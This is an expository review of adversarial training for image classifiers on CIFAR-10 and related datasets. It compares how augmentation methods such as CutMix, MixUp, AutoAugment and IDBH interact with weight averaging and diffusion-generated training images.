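# Data augmentation alongside diffusion-generated images in adversarial training

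## Background: adversarial training, generated images and image augmentation

Adversarial training aims to make an image classifier keep the same label for a picture after small, deliberately chosen changes. An attacker who can compute how an ordinary neural network's output depends on each pixel can usually make it mislabel a picture it had classified correctly, using a change too faint for a person to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training generates them throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

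Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. Since 2021 researchers have supplied much of it with diffusion models, which produce new images by removing noise step by step from a random start. Augmentation is an older method that takes less computation. It randomly alters the existing training images by cropping them, covering part of them or pasting two together. Published results conflict on whether augmentation still adds robustness when generated images are also used. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (32×32 pixels) in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

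### The inner attack and the outer update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label and f the network with parameters θ. The attacker changes the image by a perturbation δ, chosen from the allowed set S. L is the loss, which increases as the network assigns less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over the data. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, S contains every δ that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. Image files store each colour channel of a pixel in 256 levels, so the attacker can change each channel by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

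The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which is usually approximated with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation inside S and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves every pixel value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any value that has gone past the limit. Training recipes typically repeat this ten times. The outer minimum is ordinary training, with the attacked images in place of the originals. The ten attack steps add ten passes through the network for each batch, so adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as normal training.

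PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

Most of the experiments with generated images use a variant called TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that a small push carries them across. The loss has a term for each. In the form that appears in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, it is:

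L(f(x; θ), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x; θ) ‖ f(x + δ; θ) )

The first term is the normal loss on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the second term penalises the network when its prediction changes under attack. The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) balances the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images classified correctly, fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. Later recipes mostly set β to 5 or 6. The second term does not contain the label y, which is useful for images whose labels are uncertain.

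### What a robust accuracy of 60% means

A robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 means that the classifier labels 60 of every 100 test images correctly, and still does so under every attack the evaluators tried within that limit. The other 40 include images it misclassifies without any attack. One model in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi et al., 2021) has a clean accuracy of 85.97% and a robust accuracy of 60.73%, so it misclassifies about 14 images in 100 without an attack and another 25 only under attack. That model is a WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and about 36 million parameters. The larger WRN-70-16, also used in these experiments, has about 267 million.

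Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper estimate, since a failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists. The TRADES model of Zhang and colleagues scored 56.61% against a 20-step PGD attack but 53.08% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks that has become the standard test, and RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses it. The DeepMind group behind several of the augmentation experiments reports results on AA+MT, which combines parts of AutoAttack with an attack called MultiTargeted. The two tests give similar results; the best model of Gowal and colleagues scores 66.10% on AA+MT and 66.11% on AutoAttack.

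Results also vary by chance between training runs. Gowal and colleagues trained ten WRN-28-10 models on the original images alone and got 54.44%, plus or minus 0.39 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained five with a million generated images and got 63.35%, plus or minus 0.12. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

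### Robust overfitting, early stopping and weight averaging

Long training rarely harms ordinary image classifiers, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that it does harm adversarially trained ones. In the paper's rerun of the 2017 experiment, robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set reached 56.8% just after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. This effect, called robust overfitting, appeared on four data sets and also occurred with TRADES, whose robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%.

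Rice and colleagues' remedy was early stopping. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. With a small ResNet-18, this version reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best version chosen using the test set. With early stopping, the plain 2017 method did as well as TRADES and the other refinements published by then. Rice and colleagues also tried two augmentations, Cutout and MixUp, and neither gave a significant gain over early stopping. Adding 500,000 images did, raising robust accuracy at the best point in training to 59.8%.

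Weight averaging takes a different approach to the same instability. Alongside the parameters θ that training updates, the experimenter keeps a running average θ' and refreshes it at each step:

θ' ← τθ' + (1−τ)θ

The decay rate τ is slightly below 1. Training continues with θ, but the model evaluated is θ'. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1−τ) steps, which is about 1,000 steps for τ = 0.999 and 200 for τ = 0.995. With batches of 512 images and an epoch of 50,000, these are around ten epochs and two epochs respectively. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe the result as an ensemble over time, since θ' combines many recent versions of one network.

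Parameter averaging does not eliminate robust overfitting. After the learning rate drops, worse parameters gradually replace the good early ones in the average. Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that averaging should help most when something else keeps successive versions of the model equally strong, so they combined it with augmentation.

### How generated images enter training

The first large gains from additional data came from real photographs. Researchers took 500,000 images from the web-scraped collection 80 Million Tiny Images and labeled them with a classifier. Adding these images to the training data raised the robust accuracy of one DeepMind WRN-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%. The collection has since been taken down because it contained offensive images, and many problems have no comparable source of extra data. Gowal and colleagues asked whether a generative model trained only on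 the original 50,000 images could replace it.

Their procedure begins by fitting two models to the CIFAR-10 training set, a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier. Before adversarial training starts, the generative model produces a large number of new images, usually a million or more. This model is unconditional, meaning it isn't told which class to produce, so the classifier has to label the images. That classifier was right on 95.68% of the test images, so some of the labels are wrong. Even when the labels came from a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, a WRN-28-10 trained on the generated images reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% when trained on the original images alone.

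Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional model, which generates images of a requested class, so they did not need a separate labelling step. To build a set of 1 million images, they generated 5 million and kept the 20% in each class that a pretrained classifier scored highest. They did not filter their larger sets. Their generator was EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, whereas Gowal and colleagues had used DDPM, from 2020. EDM has an FID of 1.97 and DDPM 3.17. FID is a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. However, Wang and colleagues could not tell the two sets of images apart by eye.

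Each training batch mixes the two sources in a fixed proportion, called the original-to-generated ratio. Gowal and colleagues write this as a weighted sum of two adversarial losses, with weight α on the original images and 1−α on the generated ones. A higher α keeps the batch closer to real data but includes fewer generated images. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of 0.3 with a million generated images and 0.2 with more. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), a study of classifiers whose robustness can be proved mathematically, also found in a preliminary test that a mix of 30% original and 70% generated images worked best.

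An epoch normally means one pass through the training data, but in these papers it means 50,000 images, the size of the original set, regardless of how many generated images are available. At a ratio of 0.3, an epoch consists of 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images. Training time per epoch is therefore the same as without generated data.

Adding generated images also changes how often the network is trained on each image. In a 400-epoch run with a million generated images, each original image is used about 120 times instead of 400, and each generated image about 14 times. In Wang and colleagues' 1,600-epoch run with 50 million generated images at a ratio of 0.2, each generated image is used 1.3 times on average. Random crops and pasted patches make repeated uses of an image differ from each other, so they have no such effect on an image that is used only once.

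### What each augmentation does to an image and its label

Each image is augmented anew every time it enters a batch, and in adversarial training the augmentation normally comes before the attack. If the attack came first, a patch pasted over the image would remove part of the perturbation, and the network would train against a weaker attack.

Several augmentation methods change an image but keep its label. Pad-and-crop, the default in adversarial training, adds a 4-pixel border on every side and cuts a 32×32 window from a random position in the 40×40 result. It usually also flips the window left to right with probability one half. Apart from the flip, the object only moves by a few pixels. Cutout blanks out a square at a random position. The best width in the tests of Rice and colleagues was 14 pixels, which removes up to 196 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

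AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment also keep the label unchanged. All three draw from a list of simple operations, some geometric (rotating, shearing, shifting) and some on colour (changing contrast or brightness, inverting the colours, or "posterising", which reduces the number of brightness levels). AutoAugment runs a compute-heavy search for a policy, a set of rules for which operations to apply, how often and how strongly. The published policies aim at accuracy on clean images rather than robustness. RandAugment replaces the search with two numbers, N for how many randomly drawn operations to apply and M for how strong to make them. *TrivialAugment* (2021) applies one random operation at a random strength, with nothing to tune. Other researchers have designed schemes specifically for adversarial training, including IDBH and DAJAT.

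The remaining methods combine images and also mix their labels. MixUp draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and blends images A and B pixel by pixel as λ·A + (1−λ)·B. The new label is the same weighted average of the two labels. The distribution of λ has a parameter also written α, which is unrelated to the batch weight. A small α gives images that are nearly A or nearly B, and a large one gives more even blends. These blends look unnatural at every point, and *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) aims to avoid this.

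CutMix cuts a rectangle out of image A and fills the hole with the same region of image B:

new image = M ⊙ A + (1 − M) ⊙ B

new label = λ · label(A) + (1 − λ) · label(B)

The mask M is 1 where A stays and 0 inside the rectangle, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Yun and colleagues draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and make the rectangle W√(1−λ) wide and H√(1−λ) high, where W and H are the image's width and height, so that it covers a share 1−λ of the image.

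Suppose A is a dog, B is a cat and λ is 0.75. On a 32×32 image, each side of the rectangle is 32 × √0.25 = 16 pixels. The rectangle covers 256 of 1,024 pixels, a quarter of the image, so the label becomes 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. If half of the rectangle falls outside the image, only 128 pixels come from the cat, and a label proportional to the visible area is 0.875 dog and 0.125 cat.

RICAP does the same with four images. It divides the frame into four rectangles at a random point, fills each from a different image and weights the four labels by area. With the point 20 pixels from the left and 12 from the top, the shares are about 23%, 14%, 39% and 23%. SmoothMix is closer to CutMix but softens the border of the patch, so one image fades into the other. In the standard TRADES loss, the mixed label from any of these methods appears only in the first term, because the second compares the network's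 predictions with each other.

### Two ways of enlarging one data set

Hand-designed augmentation and generated images both start from the same 50,000 photographs and give the network more to learn from, but they produce different kinds of picture. Gowal and colleagues used the feature space of an image-recognition network to find the nearest real or sampled image to each sample. For MixUp pictures, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For DDPM samples, both shares were 29%. On this measure, MixUp pictures stay close to the training set, while DDPM samples are more often close to images the network has not seen.

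That difference gives some reason to expect each method to supply what the other lacks, and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined them on that expectation. But their gains may not fully add up, because augmentation helps a robust classifier partly by limiting robust overfitting, and Wang and colleagues found that EDM images eliminate robust overfitting by themselves.

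## CutMix with weight averaging on the original images alone

In 2020, three papers tested augmentations beyond pad-and-crop in adversarial training and concluded that they did not help. A year later, Rebuffi and colleagues trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images but added weight averaging, and CutMix then raised robust accuracy by about 3 points. Their experiment measures how much CutMix can help without generated images.

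### The negative results of 2020

Rice and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 with Cutout squares from 2 to 20 pixels wide and with MixUp at α from 0.2 to 2.0. The best Cutout run finished training at 51.2% robust accuracy and the best MixUp run at 50.9%, while plain adversarial training under the same settings ends near 44%. At its best point during training, though, plain adversarial training reached 53.3%, compared with 53.3% for Cutout and 53.7% for MixUp. The augmentations slowed robust overfitting but barely raised the peak, which early stopping already recovers. Rice and colleagues concluded that weak augmentation doesn't prevent the overfitting, and that strong augmentation keeps the network from fitting its training images.

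In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) compared Cutout and MixUp with their own method, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as its input images during training. Neither augmentation beat the early-stopped baseline of 52.79%, while their method reached 55.39%. They used the same augmentation settings as Rice and colleagues (a 14-pixel square for Cutout and α = 1.4 for MixUp), so their result is more a replication of the earlier result than an independent test of it.

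In the third paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind studied how choices such as network size affect robustness. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, they too concluded that nothing beyond pad-and-crop helped, but without investigating augmentation thoroughly. They also showed that weight averaging improves robustness on many models and data sets, so a lack of averaging is a less likely explanation for their negative result than for the other two.

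### Why averaging might change the answer

The hypothesis that weight averaging works as an ensemble came from training curves for a WRN-28-10. With 500,000 external photographs added, the network did not overfit even without averaging, but averaging still improved it, so averaging does more than counter overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that an ensemble gains most when its members are equally strong and make different mistakes. If so, an augmentation that keeps robust accuracy stable late in training should gain more from averaging than pad-and-crop does, even if its best single checkpoint is no better.

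Without weight averaging, MixUp's robust accuracy held steady after the learning rate dropped, while pad-and-crop's began to fall immediately. But MixUp's best checkpoint was clearly worse than pad-and-crop's, so anyone comparing only best checkpoints would have rejected MixUp. With averaging, the pad-and-crop model slowly lost accuracy after the learning rate drop, while the MixUp model improved until the end of training and finished higher.

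Roughly the same pattern appears in how much weight averaging adds to each method. For pad-and-crop, it raised robust accuracy by 0.78 points, from 53.66% to 54.44%. In their March 2021 preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues reported gains of 2.05 points for Cutout, which overfits, 3.14 for CutMix, which does not, and up to 5.79 for MixUp.

One result fits the hypothesis badly. A network trained with no augmentation, not even pad-and-crop, went from 42.27% to 49.74% with averaging, a gain of 7.47 points. Robust overfitting should be worst without augmentation, so under the hypothesis averaging should help little. Rebuffi and colleagues give the figure only as a reference value and do not discuss it. It suggests that averaging also helps for reasons unrelated to equally strong checkpoints, at least when the network is weak. Pad-and-crop, the default augmentation, adds more than 11 points without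 averaging and nearly 5 with it, more than any other augmentation adds on top of it.

### MixUp's mixing rate

MixUp worked best with a small α, which keeps most blends close to one original. On a WRN-28-10 with weight averaging, the best α was 0.2. Robust accuracy was 55.61% at α = 0.1, 55.27% at 0.5 and 53.75% at 1.4. Without averaging, robust overfitting returned when α was too small, and the network underfitted the training images when α was too large.

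Even with weight averaging, MixUp at α = 1.4 scores below the averaged pad-and-crop baseline of 54.44%. Rice and colleagues chose this α in 2020, and Wu, Xia and Wang copied it that year. Their negative result for MixUp thus had two causes, the lack of averaging and a blend that was too strong. Rice and colleagues picked 1.4 because it gave the lowest robust error at the end of training, where strong regularisation helps by limiting overfitting. They also used a smaller network and the plain 2017 loss, so the best α may differ between the two set-ups.

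The published MixUp curve is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the paper. At α = 0, MixUp blends nothing and is the same as pad-and-crop. The curve is labelled 53.66% at that point, with weight averaging, but elsewhere the paper reports 53.66% as the pad-and-crop score without averaging. The comparison at α = 1.4 holds either way, because 53.75% is at best about equal to the baseline.

### The main experiment

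For the full comparison, Rebuffi and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with TRADES for 400 epochs, using batches of 512 images and an averaging rate τ of 0.999. The learning rate started at 0.2 and fell tenfold two-thirds of the way through. The training attack used ten steps. Training a WRN-28-10 took about 2.5 hours on 32 Google TPU v3 cores.

For each setting, they trained two models, stopped each one early using a separate set of 1,024 images, and kept the one that did better on that set. They measured its robust accuracy on the test images with AA+MT. For CutMix, they drew the patch size at random, as in the original method.

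In standard TRADES, the attack pushes the network's prediction away from its own prediction on the clean image. In the version in Rebuffi and colleagues' appendix, the attack instead pushes the prediction away from the mixed label, such as a 75/25 split for an image that is three-quarters dog and one-quarter cat. The paper's main text describes the standard attack, so it is somewhat unclear which one to use to reproduce the recipe exactly.

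CutMix raised robust accuracy on every network they tried. All the scores below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with weight averaging on both sides.

| Network | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix | Gain (points) | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 1.76 | 83.12% | 80.57% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 2.28 | 84.68% | 83.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 3.06 | 84.32% | 86.09% |
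| WRN-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | 2.96 | 84.89% | 86.18% |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 3.56 | 85.80% | 87.80% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 | 86.02% | 87.25% |

Among the Wide ResNets, the gain in robust accuracy was around 3 points and showed no steady trend with model size. The ordinary ResNets gained less, and CutMix lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 2.55 points, whereas it raised the clean accuracy of every Wide ResNet. This would be expected if the smaller networks lack the capacity to fit images that are both pasted together and adversarially perturbed. Capacity mattered more when training included 500,000 external photographs, where CutMix helped the WRN-70-16 but hurt the WRN-28-10.

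The gain is well outside the variation between runs. Ten WRN-28-10 models trained with CutMix scored 57.50% (±0.24 points), and ten trained with pad-and-crop scored 54.44% (±0.39 points). Rebuffi and colleagues do not define the ± figures, but the gap of 3.06 points is nearly eight times the larger one. They repeated only these two settings ten times because adversarial training takes so much compute. Every other row of the table reports the better of two models, which is enough to support a gain of 3 points but not to rank the gains of different networks.

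The main comparison uses an averaging rate of τ = 0.999 for both methods, which probably favours CutMix a little. CutMix kept improving as τ rose from 0.9 to 0.999, the highest value tried. Pad-and-crop did best at 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 updates instead of the last 1,000, because a longer average includes too many overfitted versions of the network. Tuning τ for the pad-and-crop baseline would therefore narrow the gap somewhat.

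A network can also score well because its gradients mislead the attacker, a failure known as gradient obfuscation. Rebuffi and colleagues checked for this. Robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 57.61% for the WRN-28-10 and 60.07% for the WRN-70-16, almost the same as under AA+MT. Square, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, found no perturbation that the other attacks had missed. On the WRN-70-16, robust accuracy fell smoothly as the allowed perturbation grew to 64/255, and running the attack for more than 50 steps made no further difference. The improvement in robustness therefore appears to be real.

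CutMix also helps under an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the total size of the change to the image rather than the change to each pixel value. It raised the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 from 72.56% to 76.12% and that of the WRN-70-16 from 74.50% to 76.66%.

### Evidence for the ensemble explanation

To test the ensemble idea, Rebuffi and colleagues first trained two pad-and-crop models independently and averaged their predictions. The pair reached 55.69% robust accuracy, up from 54.44% for one model. Two CutMix models together reached 56.35%, 3.82 points more than one alone. They took the larger gain as a sign that CutMix produces networks that differ more from run to run.

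The two ensembling gains may have different baselines. The single CutMix model must have scored about 52.5%, far below the averaged CutMix model's 57.50%, so it did not use weight averaging. But the 54.44% baseline for pad-and-crop is the paper's figure with averaging. Measured from the unaveraged 53.66%, the pad-and-crop pair gained about 2 points. CutMix still gains more from ensembling, though by a smaller margin than the paper reports.

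Training many separate networks takes a lot of computation. Weight averaging can replace such an ensemble within a single training run if the network's output changes in proportion to small changes in its parameters, because the output at the average of several parameter settings then equals the average of their outputs. Rebuffi and colleagues support this with the observation that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, but they do not measure how closely the averaged network matches an ensemble of its past versions.

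They measured whether those past versions disagree. They took the network after 34,000, 36,000 and 38,000 updates from a single WRN-28-10 run without averaging, which lasted about 39,000 updates. The three versions had almost identical robust accuracy, at 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%. Yet of the 10,000 test images, each version misclassified an average of 888 that the other two both got right, nearly a fifth of its errors. An ensemble can correct many such errors because the other members outvote the one that is wrong.

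However, the three versions are further apart than those that mainly make up the average. With τ = 0.999, a version from 2,000 updates ago has only about 14% of the weight of the newest. Versions closer together presumably agree more often, so 888 likely overstates the diversity that averaging benefits from. The experiment shows that equally accurate checkpoints can fail on different images, as the explanation requires, but not how much of the 3-point gain comes from that.

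### Why patches gained more than blends

Rebuffi and colleagues compared six augmentations on the WRN-28-10 with weight averaging. CutMix, Cutout, RICAP and SmoothMix, which all cover or replace a region of the image, clearly beat the pad-and-crop baseline, and CutMix did best. MixUp, which blends two images at every pixel, gained only about a point. The paper gives this gain as 0.91 points in one place, but the robust accuracy of 55.62% in its appendix implies 1.18.

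The size of the change to the image does not explain the difference. With a fixed patch size, Cutout and CutMix both worked best with squares about 20 pixels wide, which cover up to 39% of the image. MixUp worked best with blends close to one of the original images. So a large alteration can help robustness if it is a patch.

Their explanation concerns low-level features, meaning local detail such as edges and textures. CutMix keeps this detail intact except at the border of the patch, while MixUp overlaps the textures of two photographs across the whole image. This matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the attack already makes the images harder to learn and the network can underfit. Blurring local detail adds to the difficulty.

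Diversity could also be part of the reason. In the preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues made the same kind of nearest-neighbour comparison as Gowal and colleagues. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 96% of MixUp pictures, 94% of Cutout pictures and 84% of CutMix pictures. CutMix pictures were the furthest from the training set, which is consistent with CutMix giving the best result. But diversity alone does not explain the ranking, because Cutout beat MixUp even though its pictures were almost as close to the training set. No experiment has isolated either explanation by changing one property and holding the rest fixed.

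### AutoAugment and RandAugment

In the March preprint and a workshop paper of the same year, Rebuffi and colleagues reported that AutoAugment and RandAugment raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy below the pad-and-crop baseline. They blamed the policies, which other researchers had tuned for clean accuracy. In the appendix to the paper's final version, however, both methods beat the baseline by about a point. The numbers below are from that appendix, for a WRN-28-10 with weight averaging.

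| Augmentation | Robust accuracy | Gain over pad-and-crop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 54.44% | |
| RandAugment | 55.46% | 1.02 |
| MixUp | 55.62% | 1.18 |
| AutoAugment | 55.68% | 1.24 |
| RandAugment without three operations | 56.51% | 2.07 |
| CutMix | 57.50% | 3.06 |
| CutMix with RandAugment, without three operations | 58.09% | 3.65 |

Rebuffi and colleagues do not comment on the reversal. Their final RandAugment result comes from a search over twelve combinations of its two settings, N (the number of operations) and M (their strength). They also chose an implementation in which a small M makes only mild changes, because some operations in the original code, such as Posterize, stayed strong at small M. Better tuning would explain a higher RandAugment score, but not the change in AutoAugment, for which they used the published policies. The later figures are a better guide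 because they come with exact numbers and a described procedure. In those figures, the automatic methods improve robustness, but by about 2 points less than CutMix.

To find out which operations hold RandAugment back, they trained a separate WRN-28-10 with each of its 15 operations alone, at two strengths. Inverting the colours scored 6.84 and 5.18 points below the median operation. Posterising scored 4.20 points below the median at the higher strength but only 0.59 below at the lower. Solarising, which inverts only the brighter pixels, scored 2.15 points below the median at the lower strength and 0.49 above it at the higher. With only 1,024 validation images, chance alone moves a score by about 1.6 points, so the harm from inverting is clear, the harm from posterising is likely at the higher strength, and the harm from solarising is doubtful. Changing contrast or brightness did no harm.

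Rebuffi and colleagues interpret this as support for the low-level features explanation. The result fits that explanation only loosely, since inverting an image changes only its colours and leaves every edge in place.

Removing the three operations and repeating the search raised RandAugment from 55.46% to 56.51%. Adding the reduced RandAugment to CutMix gave 58.09%, 0.59 points more than CutMix alone. This gain is much less certain than the gain from CutMix itself, because 58.09% is the best result from twelve settings, each trained only twice, and ten identical CutMix runs vary by 0.24 points.

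### Other data sets

CutMix also helped on CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy under AA+MT from 28.75% to 30.50% for the WRN-28-10 and from 30.62% to 33.24% for the WRN-70-16. The larger model's clean accuracy rose from 59.65% to 65.76%. Under AutoAttack, the two CutMix models scored 29.80% and 32.43%, about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than under AA+MT, so the two tests are not interchangeable here, though they nearly are on CIFAR-10. The larger model's AutoAttack score was still 2.40 points above the best earlier result without external data.

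On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy rose from 21.83% to 23.83%, while its clean accuracy rose only from 53.27% to 53.69%.

The gain was weakest on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers in which each image is labelled with its central digit. Robust accuracy rose only from 56.83% to 57.32%. This 0.49-point gain is close to the variation between identical pad-and-crop runs on CIFAR-10, so it may be chance. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected little, because SVHN images often show several digits. A pasted patch can bring in a neighbouring digit that is unrelated to the label of the image it came from, or cover only background and leave the central digit untouched, and CutMix would still change the label in proportion to the patch's area. Clean accuracy rose more, from 92.87% to 94.52%.

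## Other augmentation schemes tested without generated images

Researchers developed CutMix, AutoAugment and TrivialAugment for ordinary training. Two later papers, prompted by conflicting results for AutoAugment, looked for augmentation that suits adversarial training. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) introduces a new augmentation called IDBH. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) keeps AutoAugment and changes the training procedure around it, in a method called DAJAT.

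### Conflicting results for AutoAugment

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (DeepMind, 2020) reported that AutoAugment and RandAugment with their default settings reached 50.37% and 47.37% robust accuracy, both below the baseline. By contrast, *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reported that AutoAugment greatly reduced robust overfitting and raised the best robust accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18, a small network, when tested with a ten-step PGD attack.

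Li and Spratling repeated the comparison of AutoAugment with pad-and-crop using the same training settings, and also evaluated the models with AutoAttack. Under PGD, the AutoAugment model again overtook pad-and-crop late in training. Under AutoAttack, it finished at 48.71%, barely above the 48.21% that pad-and-crop reached with early stopping. On a much narrower network, WRN-34-1, AutoAugment finished below pad-and-crop. The WRN-34-1 checkpoint selected using PGD also scored lower under AutoAttack than the last checkpoint (42.62% vs. 43.28%).

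Li and Spratling suspect that part of the remaining disagreement arises because different tests used the name AutoAugment for different sets of operations. The original recipe includes a flip, pad-and-crop and a 16-pixel Cutout square, but some of the earlier tests may have used only its colour and shape operations.

### Hardness and diversity

To explain why some augmentations fail, Li and Spratling separated two properties. The first, hardness, is a ratio:

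hardness = R(plain test images) / R(augmented test images)

R is the robust accuracy, under a 50-step PGD attack, of a network adversarially trained without augmentation. The paper's network scored 46.93% on the plain test images and about 30% on the same images rotated by 15 degrees. The rotation's hardness is the ratio of these two accuracies, about 1.56.

They then trained WRN-34-1 networks with twelve operations, most of them at seven levels of hardness. Harder augmentation generally reduced robust overfitting. As hardness increased, robust accuracy rose and then fell, while clean accuracy usually began to fall earlier. They attribute these declines to limited network capacity, because a small network eventually cannot fit images that are both distorted and attacked. If so, the best hardness depends on the network's capacity.

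Diversity had fewer drawbacks. Li and Spratling varied it while holding hardness roughly constant, for example by drawing from ten operations instead of one, or by letting Cutout blank a different square each time instead of the same one. Both changes reduced overfitting and improved clean and robust accuracy. Varying the strength of a single operation was less effective. It raised clean accuracy for almost every operation but clearly improved robust accuracy only for rotation and for versions of Cutout and cropping fixed to one position.

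Shifting the image and changing its colour saturation did not follow the pattern, and at the third level of hardness they did no better than training without augmentation. An operation can evidently make test images easier to attack without making training images harder to fit, which Li and Spratling call a defect of the hardness measure.

Li and Spratling adapted their measure from the affinity score in *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), a study of ordinary training. The score measures how closely augmented images resemble the original data. They contrast their own finding with that line of work, which they say favours as much hardness as possible. But *Affinity and Diversity* concludes that the best augmentations balance affinity and diversity, which is close to what Li and Spratling recommend.

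### IDBH

IDBH, short for Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness, starts by replacing pad-and-crop with Cropshift. Cropshift removes a chosen total of N rows and columns, divided at random among the four sides, and places the remaining region at a random position in a black 32×32 frame. With N = 8, it might remove 3 columns and 5 rows, which leaves a region 29 pixels wide and 27 high. Pad-and-crop with a 4-pixel border removes 0 to 4 rows and 0 to 4 columns, so the border width does not fix how much of the image remains.

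The full scheme applies a flip, Cropshift, one colour or shape operation, and Random Erasing, which wipes out a rectangle, in that order. Li and Spratling searched 80 combinations of strengths and probabilities for each network. For the WRN-34-1, they chose a Cropshift of at most 5 lines and no erasing. The PreAct ResNet-18 did best with a Cropshift of up to 10 lines and erased rectangles covering 2% to 33% of the image. For this network, the "weak" version of the scheme erases half of the time and the "strong" version always does.

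For the comparison below, they trained with the plain 2017 adversarial loss for 200 epochs, or longer for CutMix, and averaged three runs. The scores are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, at the best checkpoint, with the gain over pad-and-crop in brackets. On the ResNet-18, the IDBH row is for the strong version without weight averaging and the weak version with it.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, averaged | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-1, averaged |
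|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 48.21% | 49.18% | 45.11% | 45.71% |
| Cutout | 49.18% (+0.97) | 50.18% (+1.00) | 45.22% (+0.11) | 45.74% (+0.03) |
| CutMix | 49.73% (+1.52) | 50.57% (+1.39) | 45.10% (−0.01) | 45.27% (−0.44) |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% (+0.94) | 49.53% (+0.35) | 42.62% (−2.49) | 43.44% (−2.27) |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83% (+0.62) | 49.25% (+0.07) | 42.06% (−3.05) | 42.79% (−2.92) |
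| IDBH | 50.74% (+2.53) | 51.73% (+2.55) | 46.15% (+1.04) | 46.70% (+0.99) |

IDBH performed best on both networks, and its gain was about the same with and without weight averaging. Tuning probably explains part of its margin over the other methods. Li and Spratling searched 80 settings for IDBH but only one parameter each for Cutout and CutMix, and they ran AutoAugment with its published policy. They also chose the best checkpoint by its PGD score on the test images, which makes every figure in the table slightly optimistic.

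Cropshift accounts for only part of the improvement. When Li and Spratling replaced Cropshift with pad-and-crop in IDBH on the ResNet-18 and retuned it, robust accuracy fell by 0.59 points with and without averaging.

These results give mixed support to the idea that weight averaging helps most when an augmentation keeps successive checkpoints equally strong. The ResNet-18 barely overfitted with AutoAugment or TrivialAugment, yet averaging improved the best checkpoints from those runs by only about 0.4 points, compared with 0.97 for pad-and-crop. At the last epoch, however, averaging added 0.88 points with AutoAugment and 0.80 with TrivialAugment, compared with 0.47 for pad-and-crop.

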